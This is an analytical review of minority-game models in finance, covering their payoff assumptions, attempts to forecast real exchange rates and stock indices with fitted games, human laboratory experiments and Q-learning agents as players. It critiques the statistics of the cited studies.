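Whether a trader profits from being in the minority depends on how often prices reverse. Suppose the next imbalance between buyers and sellers is on average c times the present one. A trader who buys when sellers outnumber buyers by 20 then gains an average of 2 units over the next round if c = -0.1, and loses an average of 2 if c = +0.1. If c = 0, being in the minority makes no difference on average.

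According to Challet and Galla, successive price changes in real markets are almost uncorrelated beyond a few minutes, and trading costs prevent people from exploiting the correlations at shorter intervals. They warn that an average correlation near zero can hide predictable moves after particular patterns. But a trader who buys a share to hold for weeks has no general reason to care whether buyers or sellers were in the majority at the time of the purchase.

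The minority payoff suits market-makers much better. They trade continually, try not to accumulate shares, and benefit when prices return to where they were. It also suits traders who place limit orders, which are offers to trade only at a better price than the current one, because these orders go through only if enough others trade in the opposite direction. For longer investments, it describes the cost of buying and selling. It is also reasonable for traders competing to exploit the same pattern, if A measures how heavily they exploit it rather than the excess demand.

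The minority game's payoff rule poorly describes how people make money in a bubble, where they gain by holding shares while others buy. It also limits what the evolutionary game can show about successful traders. An agent with a gene value near 0 or 1 may keep that value for a thousand rounds because it is nearly breaking even on points, while losing money on the shares it has bought.

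## Fitting the games to real price series

A game with a doubtful payoff rule might still be useful for forecasting. From about 2000, physicists at Oxford and elsewhere gave artificial populations real price data and counted how often the populations predicted the next price move correctly.

### Feeding a game real price moves

Johnson, Lamper and colleagues used hourly dollar-yen exchange rates from 1990 to 1999 in *Application of multi-agent games to the prediction of financial time-series* (2001). They reduced the rates to a sequence of rises and falls and substituted it for the history in a game with fixed tables. The agents played as usual, except that their tables scored points for matching the real moves. The researchers then combined the agents' choices for each hour into one forecast.

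The combined forecast was right in about 54% of hours, compared with 50% on an artificial random walk. Trading on the combined forecast also made more money than dividing the investment equally among the agents and letting each trade on its own forecast.

A rate of 54% is very unlikely to be luck. Ten years contain roughly 60,000 trading hours, so chance would rarely move the rate more than half a point from 50%. But Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki (2013), in *Grand canonical minority game as a sign predictor*, call the result unreproducible because Johnson and colleagues did not give the number of agents, the number of tables or the memory length. Readers also cannot tell whether Johnson's team tried several settings and kept the best.

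The profit was theoretical because the trader had to open and close a position every hour, and Johnson and colleagues say that trading costs would be prohibitive. If all hourly moves were the same size, being right 54% of the time would earn, on average, 8% of one move per trade. With moves of 0.1%, that is 0.008%, and any larger cost per trade would turn the profit into a loss.

To forecast further ahead, the researchers train the game on past prices and then stop feeding it real ones. The agents' orders then move the price, and these simulated moves become the history. Running many copies of the game with different tables gives a range of possible future prices. Jefferies and colleagues suggested using such ranges to manage risk as well as to speculate.

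### Whether large moves are easier to predict

In *Predictability of large future changes in a competitive evolving population* (2002), Lamper, Howison and Johnson reported that a game becomes more predictable before a large change. They simulated the market with a game of 101 agents, each with two tables and a memory of three rounds. An agent traded only if one of its tables had been right in at least 53% of the last 100 rounds. The researchers then tried to forecast this game with a second one, using only the first game's output.

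Lamper and colleagues did not need to know which agent held which table. Suppose 50 of the possible tables currently meet the 53% minimum, and 30 of them recommend buying while 20 recommend selling. The expected excess demand is then proportional to the difference, 10, and the variance of the forecast error is proportional to the total, 50. When the researchers compared second games with different settings, the one with the same settings as the first game produced the forecasts that correlated best with the first game's output.

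Forecasting several rounds ahead means following every possible sequence of outcomes and updating the tables' scores along each one. Sometimes nearly all the likely sequences lead to a similar large move, so the range of forecasts is narrow. The researchers call this a predictable corridor. They fitted the second game to the first 3,000 of 5,000 rounds and examined the 20 largest moves in the rest. About half came in predictable corridors, where both size and direction could be forecast. For the others, the range was wide, but the forecast direction was usually right.

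In a game, a narrow corridor should precede a large move, because a large move requires many agents to act together. Many of the leading tables must therefore agree, and their scores show this in advance. But a trader also needs to know how often a narrow corridor appears and no large move follows. The second game had the same rules as the first, an advantage nobody has with a real market. The sudden price drop that Johnson and colleagues forecast in their 2001 paper was also simulated.

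Gupta, Hauser and Johnson, in *Using Artificial Market Models to Forecast Financial Time-Series*, later acknowledged that the early attempts lacked a clear formal method, and proposed one. With a memory of one round there are only four tables: always up, always down, same as last time and opposite of last time. These make six different pairs. Gupta and colleagues used a Kalman filter to estimate how common each pair was among the traders. The filter revises its estimate after each new observation and calculates how large its errors are likely to be.

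They applied this method to more than 4,000 hourly dollar-yen rates from 1993 and 1994 and accepted a forecast only when its expected error was small. They accepted about 100 forecasts, all near the beginning of the series, and counted over 90 of them as good. After a few large errors, the filter's expected error grew too large for any more forecasts to be accepted.

The 90% is the share of forecasts whose error was within the expected range, not the share that got the direction right. Gupta and colleagues also rescaled the data so that the most extreme changes were at -1 and +1, which made ordinary hourly changes very small. A forecast of almost no change might therefore have passed the same test. *Inferring the Composition of a Trader Population in a Financial Market* (2007) extends the method and suggests that it could improve forecasts of real prices.

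### Pockets of predictability

An agent's choice two rounds from now usually depends on what happens in the next round, but Andersen and Sornette noticed in *A Mechanism for Pockets of Predictability in Complex Adaptive Systems* that it sometimes doesn't.

Suppose that five agents remember two rounds and that the price has just risen. After the next round, the history will be either "rise, fall" or "rise, rise". The agents' best tables recommend the following:

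| Agent | After rise, fall | After rise, rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy | Buy |
| 2 | Buy | Buy |
| 3 | Buy | Buy |
| 4 | Sell | Buy |
| 5 | Sell | Buy |

Agents 1, 2 and 3 will buy in either case. Andersen and Sornette call these agents' tables decoupled, because the action they give doesn't depend on the next outcome. Three buyers out of five are a majority, so the price will rise two rounds from now. Excess demand will then be +1 if the price falls in the next round and +5 if it rises.

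If agent 3's table recommended selling in both cases, the decoupled tables would produce two buyers and one seller, and the result would depend on agents 4 and 5. In general, the price direction is certain if the net orders from decoupled tables exceed half the number of agents. ("Certain" is slightly too strong, because the next outcome also changes the scores and may cause some agents to switch tables. Andersen and Sornette ignore this.)

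At any moment, half of all possible tables are decoupled, since two entries agree by chance half the time. But if 101 agents used unrelated tables, the decoupled buyers and sellers would largely cancel out, and the chance of meeting the condition would be less than one in a trillion. In a simulated minority game with 12 tables per agent and a memory of three rounds, 17.5% of rounds met the condition, because agents with so many tables to choose from crowd onto the same successful ones.

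These pockets were most common when memories were short, which is also when Savit and colleagues found that each side wins equally often after every history. Both results can hold because the history alone gives no advantage on average, while the tables' current scores may show which side is about to be crowded.

Nobody can see the tables of real traders, so Andersen and Sornette fitted ten dollar games to 61 daily returns of the Nasdaq Composite, an index of US shares. They kept the agents' tables fixed for the next 62 days, fed the games the real returns, and let the ten games vote on the next day's direction. They then checked whether the forecasts were better on days when the decoupled tables gave a stronger signal:

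| Days with a strong enough signal | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| 62 (all) | 53% |
| 49 | 61% |
| 39 | 67% |
| 23 | 65% |
| 17 | 82% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 6 | 67% |

The 82% success rate represents 14 correct forecasts out of 17. Coin tossing would do at least that well about once in 160 attempts, but this is the most impressive of several overlapping results. For the 39 days selected with a lower minimum signal strength, the chance of coin tossing doing at least as well is about 3%. The pattern is encouraging, but it comes from three months of one index, and Andersen and Sornette did not deduct trading costs or test a simple rule on the same days.

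### Reverse engineering the Nasdaq

Wiesinger, Sornette and Satinover (2010), in *Reverse Engineering Financial Markets with Majority and Minority Games using Genetic Algorithms*, ran a much larger test, with 606 one-day forecasts of the same index. They used a genetic algorithm to search for populations of agents that produced returns closest to the real returns over a recent period (25 days in the example they show). The algorithm starts with random populations, recombines the best ones, adds random changes and repeats. For each forecast, they ran the search ten times and used the ten resulting populations to predict the next day.

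The algorithm chose the agents' tables but not the mix of agent types. Wiesinger and colleagues fitted five games separately, and in the mixed one they fixed the shares at half minority and half majority players. Agents in all five could stay out of the market. The average rates of correct forecasts were:

| Game | All 606 days | 202 trending days | 404 other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 55% | 57% | 53% |
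| Majority | 57% | 66% | 53% |
| Majority with delayed payoff (based on the dollar game) | 57% | 67% | 52% |
| Minority with delayed payoff | 54% | 58% | 52% |
| Half minority, half majority | 56% | 67% | 51% |

Over all days, each game did better than at least 98% of 1,000 random forecasters. On days without a trend, none of the five results was significant at the 5% level.

Random guessing is too easy a benchmark for the trending days. Wiesinger and colleagues defined a trending period as one in which the index moved in the same direction on at least two days out of three. Always predicting that direction would therefore be right at least 67% of the time, as often as the best games. A forecaster would not know the direction in advance, but could predict whichever direction had been more common over the past 25 days. Once the trend had lasted that long, this method would be right about 65%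 of the time if the days were otherwise independent.

This can account for the overall result too. Someone who was right on 67% of trending days and guessed at random on the others would be right on about 56% of all days. Wiesinger and colleagues fairly describe their procedure as a good way to detect trends, but counting rises and falls might detect them as well. They did not allow for trading costs. Two of their six test periods overlap by nearly two months in 1984, so some days count as both trending and non-trending.

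A good fit can be misleading, as an earlier study of the Shanghai index shows. In *Predictability of Shanghai Stock Market by Agent-based Mix-game Model*, Gou combined majority and minority players and used a genetic algorithm to choose their tables. Over 200 days of data from 2002 and 2003, the fitted games were right 59% to 62% of the time. Pure minority games with the same settings were right only 46% to 52% of the time, but the algorithm had selected the tables to suit the mixed game.

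Gou then moved the 200-day period forward by 100 days, and the game whose results she shows was still right more than 60% of the time, but the algorithm had already used half of those days. When she moved the period forward by 215 days, so that all the data were new, the rate fell to just above 50%. She concluded that the tables need adjusting over time. Wiesinger and colleagues refit theirs every day and still found little predictive success outside trending periods.

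Later papers report successes in less detail. In *Minority game data mining for stock market predictions*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2010) tested their method on a few Chinese stocks and the dollar-renminbi exchange rate and found results "statistically better than a random walk". *Collective game behavior learning with probabilistic graphical models* (2016) uses a probabilistic model to infer the agents' behaviour from stock indices and predict whether the indices will rise or fall.

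### One agent instead of a crowd

Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki examined whether forecasting requires many agents. They first used an artificial series in which each value depended on the previous three and on random noise, so that even a perfect forecaster would be right only 77% of the time. For a fixed total number of tables, the forecasts improved when fewer agents held more tables each. A single agent with every possible table forecast best.

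A crowd can do worse than its best table because agents without a good table can outvote those that have one. Jefferies and colleagues had seen "collective intelligence" in their combined forecast, which made more money than the agents did separately. The two results are compatible, since a crowd can do better than its average member without matching its best table.

Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki also found that minority and majority games forecast an outside series equally well. In the majority game, tables gain points for predicting the real move correctly, and the forecast follows most of the agents. The minority game rewards wrong predictions but also forecasts the opposite of what most agents choose, so the two reversals cancel out. If both games predict a market equally well, the forecasts can't be used to tell which game its traders are playing. Wiesinger and colleagues took the agents'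 excess demand directly as the forecast, so their minority and majority games could give different results.

A test on real prices used short-term movements in futures on the index of the 20 largest companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. A single agent with a memory of one step predicted correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 68% for a simple linear filter, which forecasts each move as a fixed multiple of the last one. The best table was always the one that predicted a reversal. Longer memories made the forecasts worse, because some of the extra tables had lucky streaks and the agent switched to them.

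In London the results were weaker and less uniform. For AstraZeneca shares, the best rate was 60%, with a memory of two steps, and no single table remained the best throughout.

Even 70% accuracy would not necessarily make money. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki explain that an investor who acts on the forecast places the next order, so the predicted price move may be the investor's own trade. To profit, the investor has to know what happens after that. The price reversals may also come partly from the way exchanges record prices. If buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, recorded prices jump back and forth between the two levels even when the asset's value has not changed, and nobody can profit from these jumps.

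### Simple rules and trading costs

The best simple rule for the hourly dollar-yen data was also to predict a reversal. Jefferies and colleagues found that a rise was more likely after a fall, and a fall after a rise. They say their agents did much better than a simple statistical rule based on how often each move had followed each history, but they give no figures for this comparison.

The opposite rule worked better on daily Nasdaq data. Satinover and Sornette (2008), in *Cycles, determinism and persistence in agent-based games and financial time-series*, tested buying after a rise and selling after a fall on nearly 10,000 trading days from 1971 to 2008. The rule was right 58% of the time, but always predicting a rise would have been right 56% of the time. Before costs, the rule earned 38% a year, compared with 9% for buying and holding. With a cost of 0.5% for each purchase and sale combined,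 it earned only about 7%.

Satinover and Sornette also developed a method from their analysis of the games. It breaks the sequence of rises and falls into short repeating cycles and bases its forecasts on how common each cycle is. It was also right 58% of the time and earned slightly less before trading costs. But it still beat buying and holding at costs of up to 0.5%, presumably because it traded less often. The share of correct forecasts is therefore not enough to compare two methods.

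The advantage did not last. Satinover and Sornette divided the period into four equal parts. Their method beat buying and holding by 55, 31 and 26 percentage points a year in the first three, before costs, but trailed it by one point in the last, from October 1998 to January 2008. They suggest that the market had become more efficient. Four of the six periods Wiesinger and colleagues used were from before 1987, when simple rules still worked well on this index.

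### Many populations, one price series

A good forecast does not show that the fitted population resembles the real traders. With a memory of three rounds there are 256 tables, so an agent with two tables can be one of 32,896 kinds. Two such agents can make about 541 million populations, but 25 days of rises and falls can form only about 34 million sequences. Even with two agents, there are about 16 populations for every sequence, and real fits use many more agents. The sizes of the price moves narrow the choice, but they are also noisy.

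Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing fewer kinds of agent, as Gupta and colleagues did with their six pairs. But a population with a memory of one round is a weighted mixture of rules such as "repeat the last move" and "reverse it", so its forecasts differ little from those of the simple rules. Wiesinger and colleagues instead measured uncertainty by the differences between their ten fitted populations. This is sensible for forecasting, but agreement among the ten would not prove that real traders use the same tables.

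In *Detecting the traders' strategies in Minority-Majority games and real stock-prices*, Alfi, De Martino and colleagues compared each price change with the distance between the price and its recent average. They infer that trend followers dominate if a price above its average tends to rise further, and that contrarians dominate if it tends to fall back. In a simulated market whose agents switched between the two behaviours, the method correctly identified a period of each.

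They then applied it to every transaction in 20 New York stocks over 80 days in 2004 and 2005. The results for single days were irregular, but averages over the whole period were clearer. One stock's price tended to move away from its recent average, while another's tended to move back towards it. This describes the prices well, but inferring traders' behaviour from it is uncertain. Jumps between buyers' and sellers' prices, for instance, would look like contrarian trading.

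Records of individual traders' orders would be much better evidence than prices, because they could show whether people use a few fixed rules, switch to whichever has worked best and stop trading after losses. None of these studies used such records, and no other published test of the games seems to have used them either.

Interest in forecasting also appears to have declined. In 2008, Yeung and Zhang still thought that minority games might make financial data predictable. Recent work has other aims. *Active-Absorbing Phase Transitions in the Parallel Minority Game* (2025) is theoretical, and Chong and colleagues studied language models as players.

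### The evolutionary game on real prices

None of these attempts fitted the evolutionary game. They all used agents with fixed tables or statistical models based on them. *Exploring market behaviors with evolutionary mixed-games learning model* (Du, Dong and colleagues, 2011) uses "evolutionary" to describe the algorithm that fits a mixture of minority and majority players, not the game itself.

Satinover and Sornette measured a market's persistence, the quantity that matters most for fitting the game to real prices. Persistence is how often a pattern of rises and falls is followed by the same move as the last time it occurred. The predictor in the evolutionary game forecasts that the move will repeat, so persistence is the share of rounds in which an agent with a gene value of 1 would be right. For two-day patterns in the Nasdaq, it was about 52% over the whole period, and it fell from 56%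 in the first quarter of the data to 49% in the last. An agent that always predicted a rise would have been right on 56% of days.

Feeding the evolutionary game real prices would also remove its most distinctive result, the segregation of gene values toward 0 and 1. Segregation depends on self-impact, and agents that only forecast recorded prices have none. Suppose agents gain a point for each correct forecast and lose one for each wrong one. With a persistence of 52%, agents with gene values of 1, ½ and 0 would be right 52%, 50% and 48% of the time, respectively. Gene values would therefore collect near 1 instead of at both ends.

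## Experiments with people

Researchers who run a laboratory game can record every choice, whereas price series do not show how individual traders decide. Since at least 2002, economists have paid people to play the minority game, usually in groups of five or nine.

Groups this small need their own coin-toss benchmark because self-impact is larger in them. Five players who choose by coin toss have an efficiency of 78%, and each wins about 31 rounds in 100, compared with an average of 40 if the group always split as evenly as possible. With nine players, efficiency is 82% and each wins about 36 rounds in 100, compared with a maximum average of 44. Volatility is 1 in both cases.

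### Groups of five

In *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games*, Bottazzi and Devetag (2007) had people play in groups of five that stayed the same for 100 rounds. Players on the smaller side earned a fixed payment, and the others earned nothing. The researchers varied how many past results the screen showed and whether players learned only which side had won or how everyone in the group had chosen.

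In most cases, efficiency was significantly higher than it would be if players chose by coin toss. Giving players information about the others' choices did not improve efficiency, but showing them more than one past result seemed to help.

The theory of the 1997 game does not predict this benefit from a longer history. Volatility in that game is lowest when there is about one possible history for every three agents. For a group of five, that is fewer than two histories, so a memory of one round is already close to the best length, and longer memories should make the group behave more like coin-tossers. But showing people a longer list of results is not the same as giving agents a longer memory, because people can remember results that are no longer displayed and may use the list for something other than looking up patterns.

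The players' choices depended more on their own earlier choices than on which side had won. In an earlier report, *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games* (2002), Bottazzi and Devetag describe many of the players as inertial, meaning that they repeated their last choice more often than if they had chosen at random. Full information about the group seemed to make them more inertial. Inertial players are closer to having fixed roles than random players are, though still some way from it.

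Few people seem to choose sides as if tossing a coin. *The Minority of Three-Game* describes an experiment in which players could state the probability of choosing each side, and only about a quarter randomised as the coin-toss equilibrium requires. Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2014), in *Strategies and evolution in the minority game*, discuss another three-player experiment, in which each player was a team of three people. The researchers filmed the teams' discussions and found that the teams rarely decided to randomise. Over time the teams thought more about their own past choices than about the other teams, especially when they had been winning.

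### Nine drivers and two roads

Chmura and Pitz (2006), in *Successful strategies in repeated minority games*, presented the game as a choice between two roads. Groups of nine played 100 rounds. In each round, every player on the less crowded road earned a point, which the researchers later converted into euros. Players in six groups learned only whether they had been in the minority, while players in the other six also learned how many people had taken each road.

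The first six groups won an average of 37.4 rounds per player, an efficiency of 84%. (Chmura and Pitz print 37.89, but the results they list for the six groups average 37.39.) That is only one win more per player than coin-tossers would get, though six groups of coin-tossers would do this well only about once in 300 attempts. The groups that saw the numbers did much better, with 40.8 wins per player and an efficiency of 92%. Their volatility was about 0.49, roughly the same as in computer simulations of the evolutionary game, compared with 0.86 in the first six groups.

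Bottazzi and Devetag had found no such benefit from extra information. Group size may explain the difference. A winning player in a group of five knows that the minority had one or two members, so the exact number adds little, whereas in a group of nine the minority could have had one to four.

Chmura and Pitz also found that players who changed roads often tended to win less. The correlation was negative in 11 of the 12 groups, and stronger when players saw the numbers. They conclude that players who change roads to improve their payoff generally fail. This may be true, and it fits the theory of the evolutionary game, in which self-impact hurts unpredictable agents the most. But losing could also cause the changes. If everyone stayed after a win and chose a road at random after a loss, the luckiest players would change least, even if changing did no harm.

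The groups also did not need fixed roles to divide evenly. Nine players choosing roads by coin toss would make 4.5 changes per round on average. The most successful group made 4.4, but its volatility was only 0.20. Frequent changes can leave the split the same, as when two players move from road A to road B and two others move the opposite way.

Every split of four players against five is an equilibrium in which players make definite choices, and nine players can form 252 such splits. Chmura and Pitz incorrectly say that the game has no such equilibrium, and suggest that this is partly why the fluctuations persisted.

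### Strategies written in advance

A person's strategy is hard to work out from 100 choices, so Linde and colleagues asked students at the University of Amsterdam to write their strategies down. After a few practice games in groups of five, each student submitted a list of conditions, each with a probability of changing sides, such as "if you lost the last two rounds, change with probability 0.5". The conditions could refer to what happened in any of the last five rounds, including how many players had been on each side.

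A computer then ran a 100-round game for every possible group of five strategies. The students whose strategies won the most rounds on average received prizes of 15 to 75 euros. The tournament took place once a week for five weeks, with 32 to 42 strategies each time and double prizes in the last week. Between tournaments, students could test new ideas against the previous week's strategies as often as they liked.

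| Players | Group size | Efficiency | Coin-toss efficiency | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chmura and Pitz, told only whether they won | 9 | 84% | 82% | 0.86 |
| Chmura and Pitz, told the numbers on each road | 9 | 92% | 82% | 0.49 |
| Linde and colleagues, week 1 | 5 | 79% | 78% | 0.95 |
| Week 2 | 5 | 78% | 78% | 1.01 |
| Week 3 | 5 | 80% | 78% | 0.93 |
| Week 4 | 5 | 81% | 78% | 0.89 |
| Week 5 | 5 | 80% | 78% | 0.93 |

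The students' strategies did slightly better than coin-tossing in four of the five weeks, but they did not improve steadily. Improving was hard partly because everyone else was revising too. But even when Linde and colleagues tested the revised strategies against the previous week's opponents, which the students had been able to practise against, only 47% did better than the strategies they replaced.

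The students rarely used long histories. More than 90% of strategies referred to the last round and about half to the result three rounds back, but only 13% went back five rounds. The more successful types of strategy did not consistently use longer histories than the others.

In every week except the second, strategies that changed sides less often won more. Each strategy played more than 30,000 games, so luck cannot explain this result, though it might explain the one for the drivers in Bonn. One student's rule, to change sides only after losing four rounds in a row, won a prize in all three weeks it was entered, but the students as a group did not learn to change less often.

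The winning rule in the last week was to change sides only after winning. This works well against opponents who change after losing, but badly against copies of itself. If two of five copies win the first round, both change sides and join the other three. All five then lose, and because they change only after a win, they stay on the same side and lose every remaining round.

Linde and colleagues then ran a simulated evolution with 107 of the strategies, in which those with above-average scores became more common and those with poor scores died out. Efficiency rose from 79% to 96%, and the share of players changing sides in a round fell from about 45% to 8%. After 500 generations, four strategies remained, and one of them made up more than 60% of the population. It never changed sides after a win, and it changed with a probability of 0.2 after losing in a group of three or four.

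Another surviving strategy never switched sides, but it was slowly declining. Five players who never switch keep whatever split they start with, so if they start at random they do no better on average than players who toss coins. To do better, at least one player has to switch when the split is more uneven than three to two.

Both rarely changing sides and changing often could produce a good result. In another simulation, Linde and colleagues removed the two groups of strategies that changed least. The remaining population evolved to change sides about 85% of the time and still averaged about 38 wins per player. Other players can adjust to someone who nearly always switches because that behavior is as predictable as nearly always staying.

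This is close to what happens in the evolutionary game without a history, where an agent with a gene value near 0 or 1 nearly always chooses the same side. But Linde and colleagues' simulation produced this pattern by replacing bad strategies, while the evolutionary game assumes that players reach it by revising their own behaviour after losses, which the students were free to do but didn't.

### A direct test of the evolutionary game

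In *Emergent dynamics of extremes in a population driven by common information sources*, Johnson, Manrique and colleagues (2019) directly compared the evolutionary game with human behaviour. In their version, people receive the same news and decide whether to pursue a resource with room for about half of them. The gene value is the probability that a person takes the news at face value, and people revise it as in the 1999 game.

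The laboratory data came from a co-author, Leady, who had described the experiments in a 2011 doctoral thesis, *Essays on Bounded Rationality and Strategic Behavior in Experimental and Computational Economics*. People played the El Farol bar game alongside simulated agents. The human players chose strategies instead of making a new decision each week, and they could revise those strategies during the game. Before each revision, they saw some of their opponents' strategies and payoffs.

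Johnson and colleagues could therefore identify strategies of the "always" type with gene values near 0 and 1 without counting how often somebody followed a prediction. They do not explain how they placed the other strategies on the scale, and refer readers to the thesis for details of the experiment. Some strategies have no natural place on the scale. For example, a person who goes to the bar only after two quiet weeks responds to the past in a definite way, and a fixed probability of following the prediction cannot represent that.

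According to Johnson and colleagues, the subjects moved over time from complicated strategies towards simple "always" ones, as the game predicts when the prize is at least as large as the fine. Polarisation rose quickly at first, seemed to slow down and then rose again. They describe this with an equation for x, the fraction of people near either extreme:

dx/dt = r + a(x - x<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

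Growth is slowest when x is close to x<sub>0</sub>, where only the small constant r is left. Johnson and colleagues see this slow period as a chance to intervene before a population splits. They say it lasts about aπ/√r, but integrating the equation gives π/√(ar), so a larger value of a shortens the period.

They set x<sub>0</sub> to about one third, the share of people who are *not* near an extreme when gene values are evenly spread. Two thirds would seem more natural, since x is the fraction of people who are near an extreme. The equation also allows x to exceed 1, which is impossible for a fraction of people. It is better read as a description of a curve with a flat stretch than as a result derived from the game.

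The average of 1,000 simulated runs looks close to the human laboratory results on their graph, but they report no measure of fit. Some of the agreement in timing could come from the choice of settings, since they acknowledge that the threshold and the mutation step can affect how fast the population changes.

A larger problem is that the laboratory evidence is hard to reconcile with a population splitting into two opposed camps. According to the abstract of Leady's thesis, people routinely copied the most successful strategies and, by flocking to them, made the group worse off. Johnson likewise writes in the 2026 paper on small language models that the experiment made subjects more alike and did not divide them into tribes, probably because of its design.

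The measure of polarisation may be part of the answer. x adds the two extremes together, so it equals 1 if half the people always go to the bar and half never do, which would fill the bar perfectly, but also if everyone always goes, which would overcrowd it every week. If the laboratory curve uses the same measure, it does not distinguish segregation from herding.

Johnson and colleagues say the U shape does not depend on how people choose new gene values, as long as they choose independently. But Leady's subjects could see what was working for others and imitated it. In Morsky and colleagues' simulations, copying the best-scoring tables destroyed the variety the crowd needed.

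### News, votes and a peace process

Johnson and colleagues also compared the game with three kinds of political data. The first came from a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic. For "hard" news, people's political alignment had a U-shaped distribution, and for "soft" news most people were near the middle. The game gives a U shape when the prize is at least as large as the fine, and a peak in the middle when it is smaller. Johnson and colleagues argue that hard news matters more to people's prospects and so has a higher prize-to-fine ratio. They did not measure the ratio, so they could choose whichever value gave the right shape. In the earlier simulations, the shape also depended on the size of the crowd and on how agents picked new gene values.

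Johnson and colleagues report a statistical test only for this comparison. They ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on 1,000 random samples of 100 entries each. The average P value was about 0.17 for both kinds of news. They count this in the model's favour because a value above 0.1 is not normally grounds for rejecting a model. But if the model and the data had the same distribution, P values would average about 0.5. An average of 0.17 suggests that the distributions differ and that samples of 100 are too small to show it reliably.

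The second comparison used data on voting in the US House of Representatives over time. For the third, the researchers collected more than four million messages from 218 Facebook groups and pages about the Colombian peace process. They classified each group or page as for the process, against it or neutral, and counted how many people commented each month in 2016 and 2017. The share at the two extremes rose, levelled off and rose again, as it does in the equation.

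The connection between these cases and being in the minority is not obvious, since the majority wins a vote in the House. For Colombia, Johnson and colleagues give the example of supporters of the peace plan who start visiting places that used to be dangerous. If many do so, guerrillas may attack, and opponents of the plan feel vindicated. The researchers call this "very crudely" similar to the game and say that the limited resource need not be taken literally. In their view, the model requires only that at any moment some people feel like winners and others do not.

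That concession gives away too much. Segregation depends on self-impact, and if outside events decide who feels like a winner, there is none.

Other processes can produce the same shape. Johnson and colleagues themselves discuss Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move to be in the majority among their neighbours, the opposite of what minority players want. In *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited*, people who learn by reinforcement, repeating choices that have worked, end up in two groups, one that always goes to the bar and one that almost never does. Chmura and Pitz (2007), in *An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour*, compared a learning rule of this general kind with laboratory data from the minority game. On Facebook, people with strong opinions may comment more. Their share of commenters could then grow because neutral people had stopped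 posting, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Following individuals over time would test the model better than comparing distributions. Agents in the evolutionary game keep moving between the two ends even after the U-shaped distribution has settled. If House members or Facebook users stay at the same end for years, a model of party loyalty would describe them better.

### The missing market data

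The abstract of the 2019 study lists four comparisons, the first of which is the laboratory experiment. In 2026, Johnson wrote that the study had validated the gene value on four datasets, covering financial markets, online attention, voting in Congress and the Colombian peace process, but the article contains no financial dataset.

Johnson and colleagues mention finance only in the discussion, where they cite in support a 2002 article by Morrin on investors who follow trends and investors who bet against them, and a 2015 CNBC report by Delevingne on hedge funds' trading programs. They liken trend followers to agents with gene values near 1 and contrarians to agents with values near 0, and say that these are the most popular and successful strategies. They did not estimate any trader's gene value or fit the game to market data, so this study does not validate the model on financial markets.

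### What the laboratory leaves out

In the games of Bottazzi and Devetag and of Chmura and Pitz, a win earned the same reward no matter how lopsided the round was. Players had no shares and, unlike traders, could not go bankrupt or raise their stakes after a run of wins. Linde and colleagues describe a web-based game that was closer to a market. One person played against 94 computer agents and saw a price chart calculated from past imbalances, but still earned points for being in the minority. People did better than computer agents with memories of up to four rounds, but usually did worse than more sophisticated ones.

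Players in the laboratory had to choose a side in every round, whereas the market models that produced realistic bursts of volatility let agents stay out. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would rush in and out together. The groups were also too small to produce fat tails. A market crash can be ten or more times the size of a typical daily move, but the largest possible imbalance among five players is 5, only 2.2 times the typical imbalance if they chose by coin toss. With nine players, the ratio is 3.

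Professional traders might play differently from students. They have more practice, often follow explicit rules, and tend to lose their jobs if they lose too much. That pressure is closer to Linde and colleagues' simulated evolution than to their weekly tournament. The Amsterdam students kept changing sides too often even with prizes at stake and unlimited practice, but none of these experiments tested whether professional traders would do the same.

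## Learning programs and language models as players

In recent experiments, programs have replaced human players, and they can practise for much longer than students. Some learn by trial and error from rewards. Others are language models, which predict how a text continues and so can answer a written request to choose a side. Because nobody writes the programs' strategies in advance, these experiments test whether the earlier results hold for more than one kind of simple agent.

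### Learning the value of each side

In Q-learning, a program learns from rewards how much each action is worth in each situation. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, had 101 Q-learners play the minority game as a choice between going to a bar and staying at home. Each agent keeps a table with one row for every possible attendance in the last round, from 0 to 101. Each row holds two values, one for going and one for staying. A win earns one point and a loss earns nothing. After each round, the agent revises the value of the action it took:

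new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × (reward + 0.9 × expected value of the next situation).

The agent usually takes the action with the higher value. If the value of going exceeds that of staying by D, the odds of going are exp(D/τ) to 1, where τ is the temperature. When D is 0.1, an agent goes 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, practically always at 0.001, and barely more than half the time at 10.

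At temperatures between about 0.012 and 0.24, attendance settled at 50 or 51 in every round, the best possible result, and volatility was 0.01. Zheng and colleagues count the agents on one side instead of the difference between the two sides, so their volatility figures are a quarter of those given here. At temperatures close to zero, the agents did no better than coin-tossers. Above 0.24, volatility rose past the coin-toss value of 1, then returned to it at a temperature of about 5.

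At very low temperatures, even a tiny preference for one option decides an agent's choice, and the crowd falls into a repeating cycle of attendances, many of them far from 50. A cycle lasts only if every agent wins at least once in it. Otherwise, the preferences of the agents that never win fade, they start to choose at random, and the cycle breaks. A little randomness helps the crowd leave bad cycles.

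*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the best state, nearly all the agents have stable preferences, while one "pathetic individual" keeps switching. This is a larger version of the three-agent game with gene values of 0, ½ and 1. With 50 agents always going and 50 always staying, the last agent loses either way, so both actions are worth nothing to it and it has no reason to prefer one.

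The bad results at higher temperatures probably come from crowding. A win raises the value of the winning action by about 0.05 for the agents who took it, and a loss lowers the value of the losing action by about as much for the other agents. All agents therefore become more likely to choose the side that just won. At a temperature of 0.5, this shift alone produces an expected imbalance of about 5 the next time the same attendance occurs, but at a temperature of 10 it has almost no effect.

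Q-learners can reach the even split that the agents of the 1999 game never reach, because they keep what works instead of drawing new values at random. But unlike those agents, they see the exact attendance, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the first 50,000 rounds before measuring volatility. The 2026 review attributes the large swings in earlier Q-learning studies to agents that considered only their own actions.

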